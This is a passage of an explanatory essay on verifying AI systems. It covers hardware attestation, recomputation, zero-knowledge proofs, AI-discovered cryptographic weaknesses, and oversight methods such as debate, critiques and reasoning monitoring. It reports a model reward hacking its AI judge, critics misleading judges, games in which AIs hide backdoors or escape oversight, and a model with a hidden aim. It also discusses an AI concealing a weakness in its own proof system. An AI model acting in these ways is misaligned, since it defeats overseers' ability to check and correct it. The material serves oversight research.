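A supplier can also use secure hardware to show which model answered. When the machine starts, a security chip measures the software, usually by computing a hash of it, and signs the result with a secret key. The officer compares the signed value with the expected one. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that this proves the calculation happened inside a measured environment, but does not prove the calculation mathematically.

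Attestation adds little overhead and is already in use. Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation against Google's internal reference values. That protects Google from a tampered machine, but an outsider who cannot see those values still has to trust Google. The company Tinfoil combines secure hardware with a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, so customers can also check which model is running.

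The drawback is that the supplier physically controls the machine. The officer has to trust the chip's maker, and trust that the chip's keys are secret and that it can resist tampering by anyone who opens the case. The measured software also has to be correct, because the chip will sign a program's hash whether or not the program is faulty.

Recomputation is simpler. Someone with the same weights runs the model on the same prompt and compares the results. This takes about one extra run instead of 72, and rerunning a random 1% of the replies adds about 1% to the total computation. If the weights are public, as Maverick's are, the officer could do this without the supplier's help, given a computer large enough to run the model.

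But running the same model twice on the same input can give different results, even if nobody cheats. Computers round as they go, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order can depend on the type of chip and on which other requests the machine is handling at the same time. Special software can remove these differences, but it usually runs more slowly.

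For a secret model, recomputation also requires an auditor whom the supplier trusts with the weights and the officer trusts to report honestly.

| Method | What the officer has to trust | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| SNARK | The hash function, the protocol and the verifier program | About 72 to 94 times with FlashProve |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, its keys, its physical security and the measured software | Little |
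| Recomputation by the officer | The officer's own computer and copy of the weights | One more run |
| Recomputation by an auditor | The auditor's honesty, computer and copy of the weights | One more run |

SNARKs are most useful when the weights are secret and the two sides have no auditor or chip maker they both trust, for example when rival countries want to check each other's AI. For an electricity company and its supplier, attesting every reply and recomputing a sample would take much less computation and probably be good enough. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents a cryptographic alternative that is about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method for a single run of Llama-2-7B, but it withstands many kinds of attack, not all.

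### Origin, truth and intent

A proof of inference shows which model produced an output, but not whether the output is true or the model has good aims. If the approved model gives an engineer the wrong load limit for a power line, the supplier can prove where that reply came from as easily as for a correct one, whether the model made a mistake or lied deliberately.

The proof also covers only what happens between the input and the output. The officer has to see the whole input, including any instructions the supplier adds before the engineer's question. A hidden instruction to recommend the supplier's own equipment could change the advice without changing the model's weights. If the supplier refuses to reveal its instructions, it could commit to them and have an auditor approve them, but the officer would then have to trust the auditor.

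Inspecting the weights would not establish intent. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. The officer therefore needs evidence about how the model behaves and how it was made, and cryptography can support some claims about both.

### Proofs of test results

An evaluator who tests a model usually cannot confirm that the supplier later serves the same one. With provable inference, the supplier can attach the same commitment to the test results and to everyday replies without showing the evaluator the weights.

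Suppose the test has 1,000 short questions with fixed answers. The supplier proves that the model produced each reply, and the evaluator's computer checks the proofs and counts the correct replies. At FlashProve's speeds, generating the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, and checking them one after another would take less than five hours. Those times are acceptable for a test run once per model, so this use is more practical than proving every reply.

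The supplier has to commit to the model before it sees the questions. Otherwise it could train the model on them, or try 20 versions and submit the best. Even then, the proof shows only that the model got a certain score. The model might have recognised the test. People also still have to judge the answers to any questions that need human judgement.

Anthropic also suggests proving that a model tried to do something and failed. Before releasing a software update, a developer could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in the update without finding any. At 39 reply tokens a second, the proofs would take about seven hours on one H100, although the developer would have to split the update into pieces of fewer than 1,024 tokens. Users would still need to read the prompts, because a model asked to look in the wrong place would also find nothing.

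### Proofs of training

Many proposed rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, note that enforcement depends on what developers report about themselves. They propose that a developer commit to a specification of the training run beforehand and then prove, without revealing secrets, that the run followed it.

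Training also consists of arithmetic. If a weight is 0.50, the training data gives it a slope of 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. A prover can turn this update into a constraint, as it can with a step of inference. A complete proof would link every update from the random starting weights to the final commitment.

Training is difficult to prove because of its scale. Suppose a model the size of Maverick trains on ten trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much calculation as in inference. If each unit of calculation took as long to prove as it does with FlashProve, one H100 would need about 8,600 years to prove the training run, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. This estimate is rough, since FlashProve cannot prove training and the weights change at every step. Still, it suggests that such proofs would require a great deal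 of computing power but are not out of the question.

A developer could save money by committing to the weights at 1,000 points during training and proving a few randomly chosen stretches between them. This would probably expose a developer who had misreported most of the run. But if someone slipped harmful data into one stretch, proving ten of the 1,000 would find it only 1% of the time. Even a full proof that the run used the declared data would not show that the data was harmless.

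A proof of one training run also does not rule out others. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask companies to use FlashProve to prove that their chips were answering users' requests instead of training stronger models. The proofs would show that the reported work took place, but a company could still train another model on chips it had not declared. Regulators would also need to know how many chips the company has and how much work each can do.

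## Choosing proof systems when the AI may be the better cryptographer

FlashProve's proofs are sound only if the prover cannot break the cryptography they use. That is reasonable to assume of a supplier with ordinary engineers, who would probably hear of a new attack when everyone else did. But an AI that finds attacks by itself might know of one that nobody has published. So for each kind of proof, the safety officer has to ask what the AI would need to break to get a false claim accepted.

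### What each kind of proof relies on

Many SNARKs depend on elliptic curves or lattices. An elliptic curve is a set of points with its own arithmetic, which is easy to do but seems hard to reverse. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the grid point nearest to a given position seems hard. Other SNARKs need only a hash function.

| Kind of proof | Hardness assumption | What else has to hold |
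|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checked in Lean | None | The checker is correct and the axioms are consistent |
| Graph test, or sum-check with a live verifier | None | The AI cannot predict the verifier's random choices |
| Rewinding an AI on the officer's computer | None | The officer restores everything the AI can write to |
| Hash-based SNARK, such as FlashProve | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and the outputs are as good as random | In many systems, a conjecture about error-correcting codes |
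| Elliptic-curve SNARK, such as Groth16 | Certain problems on the curve are hard | In many systems, an honest set-up |
| Lattice-based SNARK | Certain problems about lattices are hard | Usually a secure hash function as well |

The set-up for an elliptic-curve SNARK often requires someone to create a secret number and then destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. For the Ethereum blockchain, 141,416 people shared this job in 2022 and 2023. According to EVM Threat Models' *Precompile Summary*, the result is safe if at least one of them was honest and destroyed their share.

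Methods that need no hardness assumptions in theory can still depend on them in practice. Computers usually get their random numbers from a cryptographic generator, and an AI that could predict the generator could cheat at sum-check. The officer could avoid the generator by tossing coins. The claim about 60 grid switches requires 60 random numbers of 61 binary digits each, or 3,660 tosses, which would take about two hours by hand. A device that measures electrical noise would be quicker. Similarly, a company that compares hashes to confirm that it has installed the proved login software relies on the hash function. It can avoid this by comparing the two files byte by byte.

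A proof cannot be statistically sound when the supplier keeps its weights secret, because the officer then has only a short commitment to the weights, and that commitment is no more secure than the cryptography behind it.

### False claims and leaked secrets

If an AI broke the commitment to the weights, a supplier could swap models without the officer noticing, because every proof would still pass.

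If the AI breaks only the encryption on the supplier's network, a thief could copy the weights. That would seriously harm the supplier, but the officer's verifier would still reject false claims, because its checks never relied on the weights being secret. Secrecy matters for soundness only when the test itself depends on a secret, such as the coin tosses in the graph test or the key a lawyer uses to sign opinions. An AI could sign opinions the lawyer never gave if it had that key or if the signature scheme were weak.

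The two kinds of damage also differ in timing. Someone who records an encrypted message today can read it whenever the encryption fails, even decades later. A proof that the officer accepted last year is still good evidence if nobody could forge one then. The officer should record when each proof arrived, since a forger could put an old date on a new proof. But this record does not help if the AI found the weakness long before anyone else did.

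### AI codebreaking in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US government standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. HAWK would need keys twice as long to recover its former security.

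For the smallest version of HAWK, which serves only as a test case, the number of steps needed for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A larger version, HAWK-512, was supposed to offer 128-bit security. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) estimates that it offers at most 108 bits and perhaps as few as 81. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no one. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had.

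Claude's other result in July was an attack on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The attack works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice.

An overseer should worry more about how Claude found this result than about the result itself. In the first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find and that improving on existing attacks was hopeless. It succeeded only after a researcher told it to keep trying, so an AI's failure to break a system is weak evidence that the system is safe. The discovery took one week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If an AI can find weaknesses faster than people can confirm them, public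 knowledge will lag behind what the AI has found.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses about how hard certain problems are, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero, and researchers had assumed that the time needed grows roughly as *n*². The new exponent is 1.9992, which saves about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. The exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network fell from 3 to 2.9995.

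No widely used proof system depends on either hypothesis. But the main evidence for both was that many capable people had failed to find anything faster, and the evidence for cryptographic assumptions is of the same kind.

In a third refutation, closer to cryptography, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions that this has led to attacks that ordinary computers could run on structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time.

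### The November result on lattices

The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, had formed to assess discoveries like these. Its first statement was about another Anthropic result, a method for attacking structured lattices with a quantum computer. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes them more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use them to protect data against future quantum computers.

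The new method changes how fast the difficulty of an attack grows. If one attack took 2ⁿ steps and another took *n* to the power log *n*, raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 would increase the first from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹⁰²⁴, but the second only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. The number of steps in Anthropic's method grows in the slower way, but from an enormous starting point. Against the weakest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible.

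The review group calls the resources required "galactic" but expects improvements. It also reports that Anthropic found no better way to attack unstructured lattices and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for them. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

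Anthropic published Lean proofs of its results. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. So people were relying partly on AI to learn how far AI had weakened their cryptography.

### The December warnings

On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for national security systems to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster, starting immediately. Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries, separate from the lattice results, about cryptography now in use. US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. An executive order had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for federal agencies' most important systems, according to Ars Technica's *White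 House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

In March, Stern (2026) listed the quantum-resistant algorithms approved for these systems. The general-purpose choices were the strongest versions of ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on structured lattices, so agencies are moving to a kind of cryptography that Anthropic now trusts a little less. The review group still recommends the move, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.

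Four days later, the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat the elliptic curve BN254 as insecure, even against ordinary computers. The warning matters more for AI oversight because many SNARKs are built on BN254. Ethereum uses it to check Groth16 proofs, as EVM Threat Models explains. According to Zellic's *BN254 security level*, it is also part of the default prover for Noir, a language for writing zero-knowledge programs.

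The warning concerns soundness. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, lets people withdraw money by proving that they made a deposit without revealing which one. Anyone who could forge a proof could withdraw other people's money. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that the service held about $444 million, and that one of the researchers behind the warning said a single forged proof could drain it. An AI supplier that used Groth16 on BN254 could similarly forge a proof that the approved model wrote a reply when another model did.

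Old Groth16 proofs still hide the secret data used to make them, because their zero-knowledge property holds against any amount of computing power. Hash-based systems such as FlashProve are not affected either. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) adds that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe.

People had known for years that BN254 was weaker than intended. Software libraries adopted it as a curve with 128-bit security, but *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026) puts its security at no more than 100 bits, and Zellic estimates about 102. At a billion billion steps per second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take about 40,000 years, so many developers kept using it, though the cryptocurrency Zcash switched to a larger curve, BLS12-381.

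That curve is now in question too. *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 7 December that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had extended the concern to BLS12-381, which the computers that run the network use for signatures. According to *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026), he called this cryptography "no longer comfortably safe", and Ethereum's plans are shifting towards hash-based methods.

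CoinLab found no reports of an actual attack on BN254. Human thieves would probably have taken the $444 million if they could, so its still being there is some reassurance that they can't break BN254. It is little evidence about an AI that wanted to keep its discovery for something else.

### How much more could fall

Aumasson, who co-designed the hash function that FlashProve uses, is confident that language models will not break the standard hash functions and symmetric ciphers (those that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt). He argues that the designers of these algorithms removed all mathematical structure, leaving long sequences of simple operations with no pattern to exploit. He adds that researchers have thoroughly explored the main line of attack, and that further progress depends on experiments that are hard for an AI to design and interpret.

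The argument about structure is the strongest of these. Claude ran its own experiments on AES, so needing experiments is not much of a barrier. The later record also fits the argument about structure, since the results from October to December concerned lattices, elliptic curves and general hypotheses about hard problems, not standard hash functions. In July, Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold against the older hash function SHA-1. But Aumasson also predicted that AI would break no established cryptographic scheme, which the December warnings make harder to believe for elliptic curves.

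He makes one exception, for algebraic hash functions such as Poseidon, which some proof systems use. These are much easier to write as constraints because they have the kind of structure that other hash functions avoid. Claude's improvement against Poseidon was also less than tenfold, but an officer who expects structure to be a weakness should prefer a conventional hash function, even if proofs then take longer.

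Fewer people defend the security of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. It needs mathematical problems with a special structure, and Green says people have found only a handful and have not studied them enough to rule out better attacks. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) says public-key cryptography rests on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might break.

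Goldwasser, who co-founded RESI, sees no sign that the foundations of cryptography are failing. She thinks attacks help people design stronger systems, and wants researchers to disclose them carefully without slowing their work. She wrote this two days before the BN254 warning. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, a technique that usually relies on structured lattices. Her company would suffer if people lost confidence in those lattices, though that doesn't make her wrong.

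Eli Ben-Sasson has the opposite interest, since he runs StarkWare, which is built on hash-based proofs and helped develop FlashProve. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), he argues that AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns and that hash functions contain fewer of them than lattices do. He recommends using several kinds of cryptography rather than abandoning lattices overnight. Green and Aumasson also consider hash functions safer than public-key schemes, so the case for hash functions does not depend on Ben-Sasson's word.

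Green mentions that all public-key encryption might be broken while hash functions and symmetric ciphers survive, a situation cryptographers call Minicrypt. This would seriously disrupt online shopping, but the officer would lose much less, because commitments, signatures and SNARKs can all be built from hash functions alone. The officer would mainly lose the more compact SNARKs and the ability to set up a private line with a supplier without first exchanging keys in person. If hash functions were broken too, only formal proofs and statistically sound protocols would remain.

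Nobody knows how likely any of this is. There would be better evidence if the AI companies published what they have tried and failed to break and how much effort they spent, as the review group has asked them to do. But an AI that would benefit from a hidden weakness in its own proof system is a poor judge of that system, so the officer should look for tests by people and by other companies' models.

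### Choices and their costs

The safest choice is a proof with no hardness assumption, wherever the officer can practically use one. It suits software that an AI writes from scratch, and calculations with enough structure for the prover to answer quickly. But a statistically sound exchange convinces only the officer who took part, and the prover may need far more computing power than the original calculation took.

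A hash-based SNARK is currently the best option for a supplier's secret model. Its main drawback is proof size. A Groth16 proof on BN254 is 256 bytes, whereas Ethereum's target for its hash-based systems is 300 kilobytes and a FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes.

Hash-based systems can have weaknesses too. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation put security ahead of speed, after developers had cut the time to prove a block of transactions from 16 minutes to 16 seconds (Brave New Coin, *Ethereum Shifts Focus From Speed to Security With New 2026 Deadline*, 2025). Many of the fast systems relied on unproven conjectures that researchers had begun to disprove, according to CryptoNewz's article of the same title. The conjectures concern how likely each random spot check is to catch a false proof. If a false proof survives one check with probability 1/4, 64 checks give 128-bit security. If mathematicians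 can prove only that this probability is at most 1/2, the verifier needs 128 checks and the proof gets longer.

The Foundation asked developers to reach 100-bit security without such conjectures by mid-2026 and 128-bit security by the end of the year, according to Particle.news' *Ethereum Sets 2026 Security Roadmap for zkEVMs With Mandatory 128-Bit Standard*. An officer should ask suppliers for the same kind of figure.

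Even a proved figure depends on how well the proof matches the software. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that protocols proved secure in an idealised model can fail when implemented.

The officer could also demand two proofs that rest on different assumptions and accept a claim only if both pass. If each assumption has a 5% chance of being broken, and the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.25%. They may not be independent, since a large quantum computer would break every elliptic curve at once. A second SNARK for every reply is also unrealistic, because FlashProve already takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Hardware attestation takes less computation and could serve as the second check. It has its own weaknesses, but if the chip uses different cryptography from the SNARK, breaking the SNARK's hash function would not by itself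 defeat the chip.

Larger parameters protect against gradual progress. An improved attack like the one on AES reduces a system's security by 8 to 10 bits, which a 128-bit system can spare. If a discovery halved its security, as Claude's attack halved HAWK's effective key size, only 64 bits would remain. At a billion billion attempts a second, an attacker could make 2⁶⁴ attempts in about 18 seconds. A system that starts with 256 bits would still have 128 after the same discovery.

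Doubling the length of a hash adds fairly little overhead, mainly by making proofs bigger. Larger curves add more. Moving from BN254 to BLS12-381, for example, lengthens each coordinate of a point from 32 to 48 bytes, which makes proofs longer and calculations slower. Given Buterin's warning, the added safety may not justify that overhead. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the review group recommends the highest level that each application can support. Those levels add more components rather than larger ones, and the new attack's advantage grows with the size of each component.

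The electricity company could combine these choices as follows.

| Task | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approving login software | Formal proof, with two independent checkers | The AI has to write software that it can prove correct |
| Showing that no switch setting overloads a line | Sum-check with physically random numbers | The prover may be unable to do the work |
| Spot-checking a contract | Rewinding, or a hash-based commitment if the officer cannot run the AI | Full control of the AI, or a hardness assumption |
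| Checking replies from a secret model | Hash-based SNARK for important replies, and attestation for all of them | GPU time, and trust in the chip's maker |
| Storing a lawyer's signed opinions | Hash-based signatures | Signatures of a few kilobytes instead of 64 bytes |

Whatever the officer picks, the company should be able to replace it quickly. Some services can change their software by a vote, but nobody can update Tornado Cash's contracts, so its users can protect themselves only by withdrawing their money. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, which would not run code without a valid proof, would have the same problem if their makers built one cryptographic verifier permanently into the hardware.

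But if people can replace the verifier, an AI can try to replace it too. The signature on an update therefore needs to be at least as hard to forge as the proofs. Stern's list reserves hash-based signatures for software and firmware updates, and the officer could do the same. The company also needs to decide in advance who can suspend a proof system, which recent approvals to recheck, and how to run the grid in the meantime.

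## Deciding between proofs and other ways of overseeing stronger AI

The electricity company could use proofs because it could say exactly what most of them had to establish. Researchers have developed other methods for work that nobody can specify so exactly. An overseer has to choose between proofs and these methods, and two jobs illustrate the choice.

In the first, a hospital asks an AI to repair its record software. When two staff members edit a patient's record at the same time, the second save overwrites the first, so an allergy a nurse has just entered can disappear. In the second, a city council asks an AI whether to make its buses free and gets a 60-page report in favour. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) uses a big public policy report as an example of work that people struggle to give good feedback on, since they may not understand the science or the implications.

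### What a proof adds to each job

The hospital can state most of what it wants as two requirements. Every saved entry must stay in the record until someone with permission deletes it, and the patched program must otherwise behave like the old one. The second requirement is easy to write because the old program serves as the standard.

Testing is weak here because the bug depends on timing. If two people each make 20 edits, the edits can interleave in about 138 billion ways. A formal proof covers all of them, but the hospital still has to trust the specification, the model of the database and the hardware. If two doctors save different doses at the same moment, the program could keep both and warn them, or it could refuse the second. The hospital has to make that choice on medical grounds, because a proof can't settle it.

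Proofs could check only part of the council's report. Suppose it forecasts that free fares would attract 30% more passengers, take cars off the road and cost £40 million a year. The AI could prove that the budget follows from its assumptions, and its supplier could prove that an approved traffic model produced the forecast. Neither proof would show that drivers will switch to buses, or that cleaner air is worth £40 million a year. The council could write a formula for public benefit and demand a proof that free buses score highest, but the councillors would then have the same argument about what to put in the formula.

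### Debate in practice

The theory of debate offers guarantees only under strict assumptions about the two debaters. In practice, the overseer has to trust that the debaters really compete and that the judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, finds true arguments more convincing than false ones. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, but often made little difference otherwise.

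Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

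Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard from a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Debate helped, but its readers finished only a little above the 50% that guessing would give. They started below 50% partly because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, as the researchers had intended.

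When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Across the debate and discussion experiments, answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers were that confident.

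AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges' results matter because a company that trains a model with debate will mostly use AI judges, since training takes far more verdicts than people can give.

A model can also exploit an AI judge by learning to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate prevents this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. In the ordinary version, it read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, it also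 read a critique by the model being trained, which earned more reward for the critique the less the judge believed the solution.

In the ordinary version, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two percentage points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

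Debate needed adjustment to work. In early runs, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, but the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly. They expect that, without such restrictions, debate training will usually produce a model that fools the judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

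A debate about the hospital's patch could end with one debater naming a sequence of edits that loses a recorded allergy, which anyone could confirm by running the sequence. If neither debater finds one, the hospital learns only that two AIs did not find a fault. The council has more to gain from a debate, because an opponent could point to a city where most of the new bus passengers used to walk. But the experiments used statements that researchers knew to be true or false. Nobody knows the right answer about the buses, so nobody could measure whether the debate had left the councillors better informed or just more confident.

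### Critiques

An AI-written critique is a shorter version of debate. One AI answers, another says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge. They scored each judge from 0 to 100 on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs, compared with hearing only from the AI that gave the answer, and made no difference for the other two.

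Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which judges in the three successful pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging. A critic can therefore help a judge assess work that the judge could rarely do itself.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairs, and the judges in those pairs did much less checking of their own once they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues admit that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

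They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, gave a possible explanation: current models can manage only a couple of turns of argument before their accuracy falls, whereas people can debate for hours. If he is right, the result supports using a single critique as a quick check today, but it is little evidence about long debates between much stronger systems. Rebuttals can sometimes help even now, as Kenton and colleagues found that a round of rebuttal during training made up for an even weaker judge.

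Critique suits the patch because a critic can present its objection as a test for the hospital to run. For the bus report, a critic could catch a misread table or a study that the AI left out, but its more important objections would be about forecasts, which are harder for the judge to check. Elasky and colleagues treat the use of critics in such fields as an untested hypothesis.

### Recursive reward modelling and nested oversight

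Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AI helpers to train better AI. People first train helpers for small jobs they can judge themselves, such as checking a statistic. Those helpers then help them judge harder work, which lets them train stronger helpers, and so on. The council might use one helper to check the report's sources and another to test its traffic forecast. The approach requires trust in every earlier helper, because a fault in one can spread to everything it later helps train.

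Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely a related scheme is to succeed. In this scheme, a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent that. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven.

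Using more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has an even chance against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, because overseeing is much easier than evading, and suppose both skills rise in line with general ability. A single step of 400 points then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% for both. Four steps of 100 succeed 85% of the time each, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

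For the four real games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success across a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

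Debate did best because stronger debaters were hardly any better at winning, while stronger judges were better at judging. The result assumes the two debaters do not work together.

In the backdoor game, which resembles the hospital's problem, the attacker had to hide a fault in a program that still passed all its tests, choose an input that triggered it, and get the program past an AI reviewer. The 10% figure is extrapolated from lines fitted to the results, and it may be too pessimistic. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest reviewers. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. Still, a proof would block this attack completely if the specification covered the behaviour that the hidden fault changes.

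### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Another approach is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which people train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, expecting some of those judgements to be wrong. They hope the model will learn the intended task without copying the errors. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

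The ordinary version of the experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a newer example of the same effect, although their supervisor, a judge, graded answers instead of supplying them. The judge solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself, but the model it trained reached 72.6%. The model's accuracy then fell as it learned to exploit the judge. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out abilities beyond its own, but the gain may not last.

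Here people have to trust how the model generalises, and Irving has seen that go wrong. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models generalise better, and he agrees they will probably keep improving, but he does not think anyone should count on it.

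The method needs little human work, because people only have to judge cases they can understand. The hospital's programmers could rate simple patches and hope that the AI applies the same standards to difficult ones. The council could rate reports on old policies whose results it knows. The programmers and the council would then have evidence about the AI's general habits, but not about the specific patch or report they have to decide on.

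### Reading the reasoning and inspecting the network

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a smaller AI can read it for warning signs. If the AI writes that the hospital's tests will never cover a certain case, somebody should look at that case. This monitoring needs few resources and no formal specification, but it works only if the text reflects what determines the answer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this is becoming less dependable as models grow more capable.

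Irving doubts that written reasoning could ever show everything. People often guess an answer and make up the explanation afterwards, and he thinks models do the same. Training can also accidentally damage the reasoning. He describes research from the institute, where he used to be chief scientist, in which training a model to be consistent made it more secretive. A lighter form of the training avoided this.

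Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out which patterns correspond to particular ideas or plans, so they do not have to rely on what the model writes. But they must trust that their tools find everything important. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed.

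More recently, Carro and colleagues tried to give three small models a true or false belief by adjusting their internal activity. This produced the intended belief 79% of the time when combined with written instructions, and worked significantly less well alone. The experiment tested changing a network rather than reading one, but it suggests that control over the internals of even small models is incomplete. The limit that Goldwasser and colleagues proved for inspecting weights applies here too.

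Unlike the others, these two methods can provide evidence about why an AI produced its answer. The council needs this evidence more than the hospital, which has little need of it if a proof covers the patch. If the AI settled on free buses first and then looked for studies to support them, its reasoning might reveal this even though every study in the report is real.

### The methods side by side

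| Method | Claims covered | Kind of guarantee | Trusted base | Cost | Evidence |
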